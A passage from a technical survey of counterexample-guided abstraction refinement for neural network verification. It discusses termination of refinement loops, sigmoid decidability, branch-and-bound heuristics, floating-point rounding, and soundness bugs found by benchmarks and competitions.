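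The baseline's results also differ puzzlingly between studies. In the residual-reasoning study, the original loop solved 784 of 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries within two hours. Cohen and colleagues used the same time limit and processor model, and took their 20 robustness properties from the original study, but in their experiments the loop solved only 397. Different settings or versions of Marabou might explain this. Whatever the cause, part of CEGARETTE's lead on ACAS Xu could come from an unusually weak baseline.

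### Refinement that brought no improvement

Using a spurious counterexample to choose which neurons to refine is not always better than using the bounds. Demarchi and Guidotti (2022), in *Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks*, tested this in their verifier NeVer2. It abstracts the network by applying the triangle relaxation to every unstable neuron, not by merging neurons, and then refines the result by splitting some of the unstable neurons into their on and off cases.

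Their existing method works through the network layer by layer and splits the neurons with the largest triangles. The new method first looks for a counterexample. If the counterexample is spurious, the method estimates how much each neuron contributed to the output and combines this estimate with the triangle areas. They tested the existing method and two versions of the new one, and each split six neurons in total.

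The test used nine true ACAS Xu properties that the triangle relaxation alone couldn't prove. The existing method proved all nine, in 6 to 15 seconds each. The search for counterexamples is random, so Demarchi and Guidotti ran each new version 10 times per property. One version succeeded in 58 of 90 runs and the other in 55, in similar times. Both versions failed every run on two of the properties.

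They think the new method fails because it chooses all the neurons at once. Splitting a neuron in an early layer changes the triangles in later layers, and only the existing method takes this into account. The new method also stops after one refinement, so it has no guarantee of completeness. The result shows that a counterexample can be a worse guide than the current bounds, but not that a full loop would fail.

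### Merging in current tools

The leading verifiers of 2025 and 2026 don't appear to rely on merging. Kaulen and colleagues reproduce the developers' descriptions of the tools in the 2025 competition, and merging doesn't appear in those of the six highest-placed tools. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that α,β-CROWN won again, ahead of Vibecheck and PyRAT. α,β-CROWN's developers say it uses bound propagation, branch and bound, extra linear constraints that tighten the relaxation, and mixed-integer programming for smaller networks.

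Some of these tools refine over-approximations in other ways. NNV, for example, first computes a loose set that contains all possible outputs, then a tighter one, and finally the exact set if possible.

CORA is the closest link between merging and the competition. The toolbox includes Ladner and Althoff's merging method, but the developers don't mention it in their description of the 2025 entry. They describe splitting both inputs and neurons, and narrowing down the set of inputs that could be unsafe. CORA came fourth in 2025 and sixth in 2026.

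Marabou, the back end in most of the merging experiments, appears in neither ranking. None of the experiments with NARv, residual reasoning or CEGARETTE combined merging with a GPU-based verifier such as α,β-CROWN, so they don't show whether merging would make the current leading tools faster.

Research on merging has continued for other purposes. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* uses it to find parts of an input that are enough to guarantee the network's answer while the rest varies within a given radius. If the guarantee holds for the merged network, it also holds for the original. To produce proofs, Elboher and colleagues combine CORA's merging with Marabou's certificates. These certificates can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so the researchers expect smaller networks to give much smaller certificates. They describe this as work in progress and have not yet measured certificate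 sizes or running times.

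## Refinements that may never finish

The merging loop has to stop because a finite network allows only finitely many splits. Other loops refine something else, such as the input region, and then a finite network isn't enough. Take two neurons that compute the same value, and subtract one from the other:

F(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), for x from 0 to 1

The output is always 0, so the property F(x) ≤ 0 is true. Suppose a verifier uses interval bounds and halves the input interval whenever the bounds fail to prove the property. On a piece from a to a + w, each neuron's value lies between a and a + w. The intervals don't record that the two values are equal, so the upper bound on the difference is (a + w) − a = w. Halving a piece halves this bound, but it never reaches 0.

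| Rounds of halving | Pieces | Upper bound on each piece |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.0625 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.0078 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.00000095 |

The verifier never decides any of the pieces, so the work doubles in every round. If the user accepts F(x) ≤ 0.01 instead, the verifier finishes with 128 pieces.

Linear bounds prove the exact property without any splitting. Neither neuron's sum is ever negative, so both neurons pass x on unchanged, and substitution gives x − x = 0. Whether a loop stops therefore depends on both how it computes bounds and what it splits.

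### When halving the input works

F is a borderline case. Suppose that on a piece of width w the upper bound exceeds the true maximum by at most K·w, for some constant K, and that the verifier also runs the network on the midpoint of each piece. There are three possibilities:

- The true maximum is below the limit by some amount m. Every piece has a proof once K·w is at most m.
- The true maximum is above the limit. The output can't jump, so all inputs close enough to the maximum violate the limit too. Once the pieces are small enough, one of the midpoints is a counterexample.
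- The true maximum equals the limit. The property is true, but the verifier may run forever.

Refinement sometimes stops even in the borderline case. The first section described an output z = ReLU(y₂ − y₁) + ReLU(y₂ − y₃), whose maximum is exactly 0 whenever the property z ≤ 0 is true. If y₂ is always lower than both other scores by some margin, the interval bounds on both differences fall below 0 on small enough pieces. Both ReLUs then output exactly 0, and the proof succeeds.

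Finding a counterexample also requires the verifier to reach every piece eventually. Consider

G(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5), for x from 0 to 1

with a limit of 0. Every x above 0.5 is a counterexample. A verifier that always continues with the leftmost undecided piece first tests x = 0.5, where the output is 0. It then halves the left side forever and never looks at the right side. A verifier that always takes the widest piece tests x = 0.75 on its third piece and finds an output of 0.25.

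Whether or not refinement would eventually terminate, splitting the input is infeasible for images, because halving each of 3,072 input ranges just once gives 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

### Progress without termination

Each round of halving on F excludes some spurious counterexamples, but infinitely many always remain. At first the interval bounds allow the first neuron to be 1 while the second is 0. After one round the two values can differ by at most 0.5, and after two rounds by at most 0.25.

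A loop is guaranteed to stop if some measure falls in every round and cannot fall forever. An order with no infinite descending chain is called well-founded. The whole numbers from 0 upwards are well-founded, since counting down from any of them ends at 0, but the positive real numbers are not, because the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on decreases forever.

In the merging loop, the number of splits still available is a whole number that falls with each refinement, so it can fall only finitely many times. The same is true when a verifier splits neurons, because the number of unstable neurons left on a branch falls from k with each split. The width of an input piece is a positive real number, which can shrink forever without reaching zero, so its shrinking does not prove that input splitting terminates.

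A well-founded measure can prove that a loop terminates without bounding the number of rounds in advance. Suppose each round either removes one of finitely many pieces of work or splits a neuron, which can create any finite number of new pieces. The loop must stop, because the neurons run out and only finitely many pieces are left after the last split. But the number of rounds can't be bounded at the start, because there is no limit on how many pieces a split may create.

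### Programs with infinitely many states

This problem arose in CEGAR for model checking when researchers moved from hardware to software. Clarke and colleagues tested their original loop on a Fujitsu hardware design with about 500 latches. Each latch stores one bit, so the latches have a finite number of combinations of values, at most 2⁵⁰⁰. A program with an unbounded integer variable has infinitely many states, and no algorithm can decide for every such program whether it can reach an error. Any sound refinement loop must therefore fail to prove some correct programs correct.

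*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems* (König, Rensink and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between progress and termination. The states are graphs, which rules change step by step. In one example, the graphs represent lists whose last node has an edge to itself. A rule appends a node, and a node with both a self-loop and a successor is an error. The loop first found a real error, because a node could start with two self-loops. With a stricter starting condition, it found a spurious two-step counterexample, and one additional predicate (a condition that is true or false of a state) completed the proof.

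With n predicates, each of which may be true, false or unknown, the abstraction has at most 3ⁿ states, so each round searches finitely many states. Each refinement also always excludes the latest spurious counterexample. But n can keep growing, and König, Rensink and colleagues point out that the loop is not, in general, guaranteed to end.

### Relative completeness

Since full completeness is impossible for such programs, Ball, Podelski and Rajamani (2002), in *Relative Completeness of Abstraction Refinement for Software Model Checking*, compare refinement with a second method that has unrealistic help. Their example is a short program on integers:

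1. Set x to 0. As long as x ≥ 0, add 1 to x.
2. Continue only if y = 25, and then only if y ≠ 25.
3. Set z to −1. As long as z ≠ 0, subtract 1 from z.
4. Report an error.

The error is unreachable for three separate reasons: the first loop never ends, y can't pass both tests, and z moves away from 0. A refinement loop still has to find predicates that prove one of them.

Forward refinement collects predicates by following the program from its start. It adds x = 0, then x = 1, then x = 2, and so on forever. With any finite list of these predicates, the abstraction eventually no longer determines the value of x and allows the first loop to end. Forward refinement never finds the contradictory tests on y.

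Backward refinement starts at the error and works out what must have been true one step earlier. The second loop can end only if z = 0. One step before that, either z was 1 inside the loop, or the program had just set z to −1, which would require −1 = 0. That condition is impossible, but the method keeps it and continues back to the steps before the loop, where it finds y ≠ 25 and y = 25. It proves the program correct after four iterations. If it discarded impossible conditions, it would keep generating z = 1, z = 2, z = 3 and so on without end.

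The idealized method uses widening, which drops conditions to reach a conclusion faster. For example, it may replace "x is between 0 and n" with "x is at least 0", which stays true however often the loop runs. At each step, an oracle makes the best possible choice of which conditions to drop, which is unrealistic. Ball and colleagues prove that if some sequence of these choices lets backward analysis prove a program correct, then backward refinement also stops with a proof, without an oracle. They prove a similar theorem for a forward analysis that gets its predicates from backward refinement.

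The theorem applies only to programs that the oracle can handle, and it doesn't bound the number of rounds. The corresponding statement for forward refinement is false, because in the example an oracle could drop every condition on x.

ZJU Automated Reasoning Group's *Predicate Abstraction and CEGAR* gives a related definition. A refinement strategy is complete for a language of formulas if, whenever the language contains a safety invariant, the strategy eventually selects enough of the language to express one. A safety invariant is a condition that is true at the start, stays true after every step and excludes the error. The example program has a simple invariant, "the program is at its first instruction, or it is in the first loop and x ≥ 0", but forward refinement never finds it.

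Forward refinement succeeds on the same program if the method instead writes x = 0 as the two predicates x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0, because x ≥ 0 is the predicate the proof needs.

Ball and colleagues also mention that termination is guaranteed if the infinitely many states fall into finitely many groups whose members behave alike in a precise sense. ReLU networks have a comparable structure, because their neurons have only finitely many on/off patterns.

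### Sigmoids and other curves

That structure disappears with a curved activation function such as the sigmoid:

σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Splitting a ReLU at 0 leaves two linear pieces that straight-line bounds can match exactly, but a sigmoid's pieces are still curved after any finite number of splits, so straight-line bounds on them are never exact.

Refinement could already run forever in an early CEGAR method for neural networks, presented in Pulina and Tacchella's *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010). The method divides the sigmoid's input range into intervals, allows a range of outputs on each, and shortens the intervals after a spurious counterexample. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so an interval of width p needs an output range of height at most p/4. Suppose two identical sigmoid neurons receive the same input and the network subtracts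 one output from the other. The true difference is always 0, but the abstraction allows a positive difference however short the intervals are, so refinement can never prove that the difference is at most 0. Intervals of width 0.04 are enough to prove that it is at most 0.01.

*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) refines only where a counterexample shows a problem. The method starts with one line above the sigmoid and one below. Suppose a neuron's sum lies between −2 and 2, and the back end returns a counterexample in which the sum is 0 and the output is 0.4. The true output is σ(0) = 0.5. The method adds a lower bound made of two line segments that meet at the true point, for example

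h(x) = 0.5 + 0.25x for x ≤ 0, and 0.5 + 0.19x for x > 0

This bound never exceeds the sigmoid between −2 and 2, and it excludes the counterexample. But it is still too low at other points, such as x = 0.5, where it allows an output of 0.595 and the true value is 0.622. The next counterexample may lie there.

The paper proves that the method is sound and that every refinement excludes the latest spurious counterexample. It does not prove termination, and no such proof could cover every query. Suppose a network outputs the difference of two identical sigmoids of x, and the query is whether that output can be positive. The true output is always zero, so any counterexample is spurious. Finitely many line segments never match a curve exactly, so after every refinement the upper bound still lies above the lower one at some x. The back end can assign the upper bound to the first neuron and the lower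 bound to the second, which makes the output positive. The loop can therefore keep finding and excluding spurious counterexamples forever.

If the true maximum is strictly below the limit, however, this loop must stop, at least in exact arithmetic. Otherwise it would produce infinitely many counterexamples, some of them getting closer and closer to a single point. The added bounds would force every neuron at that point onto its true curve, making it a real input whose output reaches the limit, which contradicts the assumption. This argument holds only if later rounds refine every neuron that is off its curve. The method adds at most 30 bounds in the first round and doubles this number each round, so with 784 sigmoids it meets this requirement from the sixth round.

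In the experiments, successful proofs needed few refinements. The queries concerned shifts such as shearing or fog, which a second network, with a sigmoid for each pixel value, was trained to imitate. For the largest shifts that the method could prove harmless within 20 minutes, it averaged between 0.6 and 4.5 refinements, depending on the networks. On ordinary robustness queries for four sigmoid networks, a strong relaxation alone gave 230 proofs, and refinement raised this to 299.

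### Tarski's exponential function problem

Nobody knows whether some other algorithm could settle every query about networks with sigmoids. In the mid-twentieth century, the logician Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison. He asked whether this remains true when statements can also use the function eˣ.

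Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) prove in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that an algorithm can decide all verification queries for networks built from ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU activations if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes.

One direction is easy to see, because a formula with eˣ can describe each of these activation functions. For the sigmoid, y = σ(x) is the same as y·(eˣ + 1) = eˣ. For the other direction, queries have to express multiplication and exponentials, although a network multiplies only by fixed weights. NLReLU(t) equals ln(t + 1) for positive t, which suggests how this can work. For numbers above 1, the condition

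NLReLU(c − 1) = NLReLU(a − 1) + NLReLU(b − 1)

says that ln c = ln a + ln b, so it is true exactly when c = ab. Similarly, for positive x, NLReLU(y − 1) = x exactly when y = eˣ.

The equivalence holds for the whole set of activation functions, but restricted networks can be easier to verify. *Verisig* (2018) proves that, under mild assumptions, an algorithm can decide reachability (which outputs a network can produce) for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer.

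Tarski's problem appears to still be open. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (September 2026) describes a positive answer as a conjecture. Macintyre and Wilkie showed in the 1990s that the answer is yes if Schanuel's conjecture, a central unproved statement in number theory, is true.

A positive answer wouldn't guarantee that any particular refinement loop terminates. For example, a program could simplify the difference of two identical sigmoids to 0 immediately, but the loop with line segments would still run forever on it. A negative answer would mean that no sound method could always decide.

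Allowing a tolerance avoids the problem. Isac and colleagues cite a result that finding the largest and smallest output to within ε is NP-complete for both sigmoid and ReLU networks. *Verisig* argues that reachability becomes decidable when every constraint is relaxed by a small δ.

### Branch and bound as a CEGAR loop

ReLU networks don't have this difficulty, since a verifier can split each neuron only once on any branch. The remaining problem is to choose the splits well. Li, Song and Li use spurious counterexamples for this in DRG-BaB, which they built into α,β-CROWN. For each undecided case, it works as follows:

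1. Bound propagation gives a linear lower bound on the margin, in terms of the input x.
2. This bound is lowest at a corner of the input box. For each input, DRG-BaB takes the lower end of its range if the coefficient is positive or 0, and the upper end if it is negative. The resulting corner is the candidate counterexample x*.
3. The program runs the original network on x*. If the margin there is 0 or less, it reports a real counterexample.
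4. Otherwise it scores each neuron. Bound propagation has already computed a coefficient A for the neuron's effect on the bound. If A is negative, the score is |A| times the gap between the neuron's upper line and the ReLU at x*. If A is positive or 0, the score is 0.
5. It splits the neuron with the highest score.

A neuron with a positive coefficient scores 0 because the bound then uses its lower line, and α,β-CROWN can already adjust that line's slope. The upper line is fixed until the verifier splits the neuron. On queries that both versions solved for a CIFAR-10 network called Base, the score that counted gaps on both sides led to an average of 43,855 branches, compared with 578 for the one-sided score. The table's overall averages are much too low to match its rows, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

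The motivating example has two unstable neurons. The sum of the first ranges from −2 to 18, and the sum of the second from −4 to 4. A rule based on width would split the first. Suppose that at x* the first sum is 8 and the second is 0:

| Neuron | Width | Upper line at x* | ReLU at x* | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 0.9·8 + 1.8 = 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Second | 8 | 0.5·0 + 2 = 2 | 0 | 2 |

The first neuron is "wide but tight", and splitting the second removes twice as much error at x*. The example contains a slip, though, because Li, Song and Li give both neurons an output weight of +1. If this weight is the coefficient A, their rule gives both neurons a score of 0. Weights of −1 give the intended scores of 1 and 2.

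### Mixed results

Li, Song and Li compared DRG-BaB with BaBSR, an established rule that estimates how much each split would improve the bound.

| Network | Mean branches, BaBSR | Mean branches, DRG-BaB | Median, BaBSR | Median, DRG-BaB | Mean time, BaBSR | Mean time, DRG-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 9.80 s | 7.07 s |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 | 52,884 | 5 | 4 | 25.18 s | 30.90 s |
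| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 | 48,757 | 52 | 50 | 40.66 s | 29.37 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 | 996 | 0 | 0 | 8.53 s | 9.64 s |

The medians hardly differ, so a few hard queries must account for most of the differences between the means. On Deep, BaBSR needed at most one branch for half of the queries. On Wide, DRG-BaB was at least as fast as BaBSR on 93% of the queries but much slower on a few others. FSB, a rule that simulates candidate splits before choosing one, had the lowest mean number of branches on all four networks and the lowest mean time on three.

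A further test suggests that the counterexample matters less than the rest of the score. When the program measured the gaps at the centre of the input box instead of at x*, the mean on Deep rose only from 8 to 11 branches, so almost all of the improvement over BaBSR on that network remained. The counterexample helped more on Wide, where using it reduced the mean from 79,847 to 52,884 branches, but BaBSR was still better.

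### When every score is zero

Li, Song and Li state, but don't prove, that their loop converges to a proof or a real violation. Their rule also doesn't define what happens when no neuron has a positive score, as in network A.

Network A computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) for x from −1 to 1, and the property is A(x) ≤ 0.6. The margin is 0.6 minus the first neuron's value plus the second's. The second neuron has a positive coefficient, so it scores 0. The candidate x* is always a corner of the input box, here −1 or 1. At both points, the first neuron's upper line touches the ReLU, so its gap is also 0. Linear bounds can't prove the property, but the rule gives no reason to split either neuron.

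A program that breaks ties by splitting any unstable neuron does not get stuck here. A program that accepts only positive scores would, and so would one that breaks the tie by picking a neuron it has already split. The scoring rules for merged networks have the same kind of gap. The problem should be rarer on images, because with many inputs a single corner seldom pushes every neuron's sum to the end of its range.

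The candidate x* may also violate earlier splits, because step 2 uses only the input box. In network A, when the first neuron is on and the second is off, x lies between 0 and 0.5 and the output formula is x. Before the verifier has adjusted the multipliers for the split constraints, the candidate is x* = 1, which belongs to a different case.

This doesn't affect soundness, because any x* is still a permitted input, so if the original network violates the property there, the counterexample is real. But the scores become less meaningful. For example, if a neuron's sum ranges from −1 to 1 within the current case and x* gives it a sum of 3, the upper line is at 2 and the ReLU is at 3, so the gap is −1.

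The missing termination proof follows from the limit of k splits per branch, provided that the program always splits a neuron that is still unstable, whatever the scores are, and exactly solves any fully split case that the bounds leave undecided.

### Neural networks that choose actions

Some networks, called neural policies, act repeatedly, and a verifier must check whether their decisions can ever lead to an unsafe state. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann apply CEGAR to this problem in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2023). Like Ball and colleagues, they group states by which predicates are true. The verifier then has to reason about the network only for single steps between groups, not for a whole sequence of decisions at once.

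Counterexamples can now also be spurious when every action on a path to an unsafe state is possible, but the policy would choose a different action in one of the states it actually reaches. Vinzent and colleagues developed two ways to refine the predicates for such cases. In their experiments, theirs was the only approach that proved any policies safe, and it had significant advantages over using nuXmv, a leading model checker.

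Whether such a loop must stop depends on the states as well as the network. If every state variable has finitely many possible values, a loop that makes the grouping finer in every round must end, just like the original CEGAR loop. If a variable is an unbounded integer or a real number, the loop could add predicates forever, even if the policy is a small ReLU network and the verifier is correct on every query about a single decision.

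## Whether the guarantees survive in running software

Most of the proofs in the earlier sections assume exact arithmetic on real numbers. Computers normally use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so most calculations involve rounding. Double precision has 53 significant binary digits and single precision has 24.

Because of rounding, the order of additions can change the result. Szász and colleagues give the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. Just above 2⁵³, neighbouring double-precision numbers are 2 apart, so the computer has to round 2⁵³ + 1. If it rounds down to 2⁵³, the result is 0. In the order 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, nothing needs rounding and the result is 1, the exact value.

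A guarantee can therefore be about three different objects:

| Object | Proof that applies | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The network over the real numbers | the soundness, completeness and termination arguments of the earlier sections | a premise is false, such as non-negative inputs in the merge rule |
| The verifier as a program | a proof that its rounding only ever widens the bounds, or a certificate for each answer | rounding errors and programming mistakes |
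| The deployed network | a proof that also covers rounding and the order of operations | the deployed outputs differ from the exact ones |

### Rounding inside the verifier

Suppose a verifier has to decide whether the sum above is at most 0.5. The exact value is 1, so the bound does not hold, but a program that adds from left to right in double precision gets 0 and reports a proof.

Interval arithmetic avoids this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. It places 2⁵³ + 1 between 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2, and the final result between 0 and 2. The program can no longer prove the false claim that the sum is at most 0.5, but it also can't prove that the sum is at most 1, which is true. A verifier that is complete in exact arithmetic can therefore lose completeness when it rounds safely, at least for properties that hold by a very small margin.

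Some verifiers that their developers call complete depend on general-purpose solvers for mixed-integer programs, which usually don't round outwards at every step. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues designed networks that exploit numerical errors in these solvers. Szász and colleagues later ran this attack on eight verifier configurations, and MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly wrongly certified images. The attack works only on verifiers that use some form of numerical optimisation, and the five that passed rely on bound propagation.

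### A correct proof about the wrong network

Outward rounding keeps a proof about the real-valued network sound, but the deployed network may behave differently. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the activation function SoftSign(x) = x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases over the real numbers. In single precision, SoftSign(15) is 0.9375, but the slightly larger input 15.00000286 gives about 0.93749994. A proof over the real numbers that the function never decreases therefore does not hold for the program.

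Szász and colleagues prove a more general result about sums. The interval a verifier computes for a sum with interval arithmetic always contains the exact value. It also contains the deployed result if the verifier adds in the same order and at the same precision. But if the deployed program may use any order, the interval for one order can miss the result of another. For example, interval arithmetic on 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, evaluated from left to right, gives exactly 1. A verifier would correctly prove that the real-valued sum is at least 0.5, yet a deployed program that adds 1 to 2⁵³ first outputs 0.

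Deployed programs change the order of arithmetic operations. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check neural network computations within a tolerance, lists parallel summation, merging several operations into one, and scheduling as causes of varying results.

Szász and colleagues show that simple rules, such as adding the numbers from largest to smallest, don't always find the order that gives the smallest result, so a verifier can't rely on them to pick a single order to check. They suspect that finding this order is NP-hard in general.

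A sound bound doesn't need the exact minimum, however. A standard result in numerical analysis limits the error for every order at once. If a program adds n numbers and rounds each result to the nearest representable number, the error is at most about

(n − 1) · u · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

where u is 2⁻⁵³ in double precision. For the three numbers in the example, this is about 4, so the deployed result must lie roughly between −3 and 5. That covers both 0 and 1, but it is very loose. The harder problem is to find bounds that are both safe and tight enough to be useful.

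### Tests with hostile and ordinary networks

Szász and colleagues built networks whose answers change with the precision or order of the calculations. These networks classify 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly in some environments and 0.11% in others. Changing the number of images processed together from 1 to 10 switched one network between these accuracies on the same type of hardware.

Ten verifier configurations ran on 100 images. A configuration failed if it certified any image, because the network could misbehave on all 100.

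| What changes the network's answers | Configurations that failed, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Precision | 10 |
| Order of additions, easiest version | 0 |
| Order of additions, harder version | 6 |
| Order of additions, hardest version | 10 |

Szász and colleagues never saw the hardest version misbehave in the eight environments they tried. It shows that verifiers miss possible orders, but not that common software uses those orders. Szász and colleagues also attribute the four passes on the harder version to luck, since nothing in those verifiers guarantees a pass.

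These networks were designed to mislead verifiers, so the results don't show how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested this more directly. It used an existing certifier that calculates with exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness, so errors inside the verifier were very unlikely to affect the results.

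The certifier limits how quickly a margin can change. If L is a number such that the margin never changes by more than L times the Euclidean distance between two inputs, the certifier accepts an input when

margin > L · ε

L is usually much larger than necessary, but the excess doesn't always absorb the rounding errors. Murray found false certificates for three ordinary networks in single precision, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, an attack found no image that contradicted a certificate.

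The result changed when Murray assumed an attacker who controls the network's weights. The altered MNIST network was almost as accurate as the original (98.33% versus 98.40%), and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the usual radius. For 24 of these, the attack found an image within the radius that the deployed network classified differently. It refuted 204 certificates (2.5%) for Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, and 370 (7.9%) for CIFAR-10. The true numbers may be higher, because the attack can miss counterexamples.

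Rounding therefore seems to be a minor risk at ordinary radii if the network comes from a trusted source, but it is a serious risk if the verifier is supposed to protect a user from the network's supplier.

### How false proofs come to light

A verifier is a large program, so it can fail because of ordinary bugs as well as rounding. A false "holds" answer usually goes unnoticed unless someone else finds a counterexample.

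*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from the 2023 competition in which Marabou reported a proof for every query in a benchmark of vision transformers. No tool found a counterexample to any of the queries, but the proofs later turned out to be unreliable. Brix and colleagues explain that Marabou passed these queries to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, which could report that no solution exists even where a counterexample was expected.

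The benchmark was poorly suited to detecting this, because its designers had removed most of the queries where an attack finds a counterexample. The 2026 competition results raise a similar question. Ladner and colleagues list ACT, a newer tool, with proofs for all 200 queries in the transformer benchmark, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT did far worse on two other benchmarks, proving 35 properties on cifar100, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN, and only 1 of the 50 true properties on SAT ReLU. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but no tool found a counterexample in the transformer benchmark, so the scores can't rule out a soundness error.

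Zhou and colleagues designed SoundnessBench to solve this problem by including queries with known but hidden counterexamples. They construct it as follows:

1. Generate small random inputs with 10 to 75 numbers each, and choose a counterexample in the box around half of them.
2. Train a network to misclassify the chosen counterexamples but to resist attacks everywhere else.
3. Attack each box again, much more strongly, and discard the counterexample if the attack succeeds.
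4. Mix in the other half of the inputs, which have no planted counterexample, so that a developer can't assume that every property is false.

The result is 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, so a "holds" answer on any of those queries is wrong. The table gives the number of these wrong answers when α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT split neurons. Both made fewer errors when they split the input instead.

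| Networks | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou, 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With average pooling | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| With tanh activations | 18 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformers | 20 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| All others | 148 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from auto_LiRPA, the library they use to compute bounds. Its code for average pooling, which replaces small blocks of values with their averages, was correct only when neighbouring blocks neither overlapped nor left gaps. Otherwise, it computed wrong bounds without warning. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi.

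The shared bug also shows why agreement between tools can be weak evidence. Two verifiers from different universities gave the same false answers because they relied on the same code.

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, although neither supports the transformers. A clean result doesn't prove that a tool is sound, because a verifier that times out on a query can't give a wrong answer to it. The hidden counterexamples may also become easier to find. α,β-CROWN found very few of them in the original tests, but it found 45 in a 60-query version of the benchmark in the 2026 competition. Once an attack finds the counterexample, the verifier stops before running the code that the benchmark is meant to test.

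ACT includes a test for such bugs that takes less work. It runs the network on sample inputs and checks whether the values lie within the bounds the verifier computed. A single value outside its bounds proves there is an error. This test could catch a mistake like the one in auto_LiRPA without any hidden counterexample, but only if a sample produces a value outside the bounds.

### Wrong answers in the competition

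From 2024 to 2026, the competition's scoring rule gave 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one. A guess therefore raised a tool's expected score only if its chance of being correct was above 93.75%, the point at which the expected gain and loss are equal (0.9375 · 10 = 0.0625 · 150).

Deciding which answers are wrong has become harder. In 2024, some tools reported outputs for their counterexamples that differed from those of the organisers' reference software. In 2025, the organisers found counterexamples that broke a property on one type of hardware but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published the results twice, once with strict checking and once with a tolerance of one millionth:

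| Tool | Errors, strict | Errors, with tolerance | Accepted proofs, strict | Accepted proofs, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 1,122 | 740 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 926 | 908 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 747 | 728 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 1,382 | 1,370 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 1,074 | 1,072 |

α,β-CROWN and nnenum had no errors under either rule. For every other tool, the number of accepted proofs fell by exactly as much as the number of errors rose. The tolerance therefore turned proofs into errors, presumably because another tool's near-miss now counted as a counterexample. Some of these proofs may have been correct for the property as written.

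Ladner and colleagues changed the rule for 2026 so that a counterexample's input must satisfy the input condition exactly. If its output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that reported it keeps its points, but the counterexample can't invalidate another tool's proof. This protects correct proofs, but it also lets two tools earn points for contradictory answers. The reference software also uses floating-point arithmetic, so the final verdict on very close cases still depends on one program.

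The 2026 organisers counted 1,135 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Most of these probably weren't false proofs. Agate, an unfinished tool, accounts for 955 of them, including 661 on safeNLP. It received credit for none of the at least 662 false properties in that benchmark and proved only 162 of the at least 418 true ones. If it had answered "holds" every time, it would have received credit for all the true properties, so it more likely reported violations without a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT's 86 errors on safeNLP fit the same explanation.

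### Rounding in the refinement loop

When a CEGAR loop checks a counterexample on the original network, a rounding error can go either way.

Suppose the property is that network B from the earlier sections, which equals 6x for x from 0 to 1, never exceeds 5.99999999. The property is false, because B(1) = 6. But 5.99999999 rounds to 6 in single precision, so a single-precision check compares 6 with 6, finds no violation and rejects x = 1 as spurious. The loop refines until no merged neurons are left, and an exact back end still returns x = 1. The termination argument assumed that a counterexample in the fully refined network can't be spurious, but because of the rounding error, the check still rejects x = 1. The loop must then return "unknown", or it may run forever.

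A tolerance can cause the opposite error. If the limit is 6.0000005, the property is true, but with a tolerance of one millionth, the check accepts x = 1 as a real counterexample in the first round and the loop reports a violation that doesn't exist.

Neither error can produce a false proof, because the loop reports "holds" only after the back end returns UNSAT. For ReLU networks, the program can avoid both errors by repeating the check with exact fractions, since the calculation uses only additions, multiplications and comparisons with zero. It should also check that the input lies exactly within the permitted region.

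Rounding during merging is more dangerous. Suppose two inc neurons have outgoing weights of 2²⁴ and 1 to the same inc neuron. The merged weight should be 2²⁴ + 1, but single precision rounds this to 2²⁴. If both neurons have the value 1, the merged network passes on too little, so it may no longer be an over-approximation. A program can prevent this by rounding merged weights up if they lead to inc neurons and down if they lead to dec neurons. The merged neuron's value is never negative, so this rounding can't lower the output.

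If the loop checks counterexamples by running the deployed program, a "violated" answer demonstrates a failure of the deployed network, but a "holds" answer normally applies only to the real-valued network. The loop could therefore answer "holds" for a property that the deployed network violates.

### Certificates for "holds" answers

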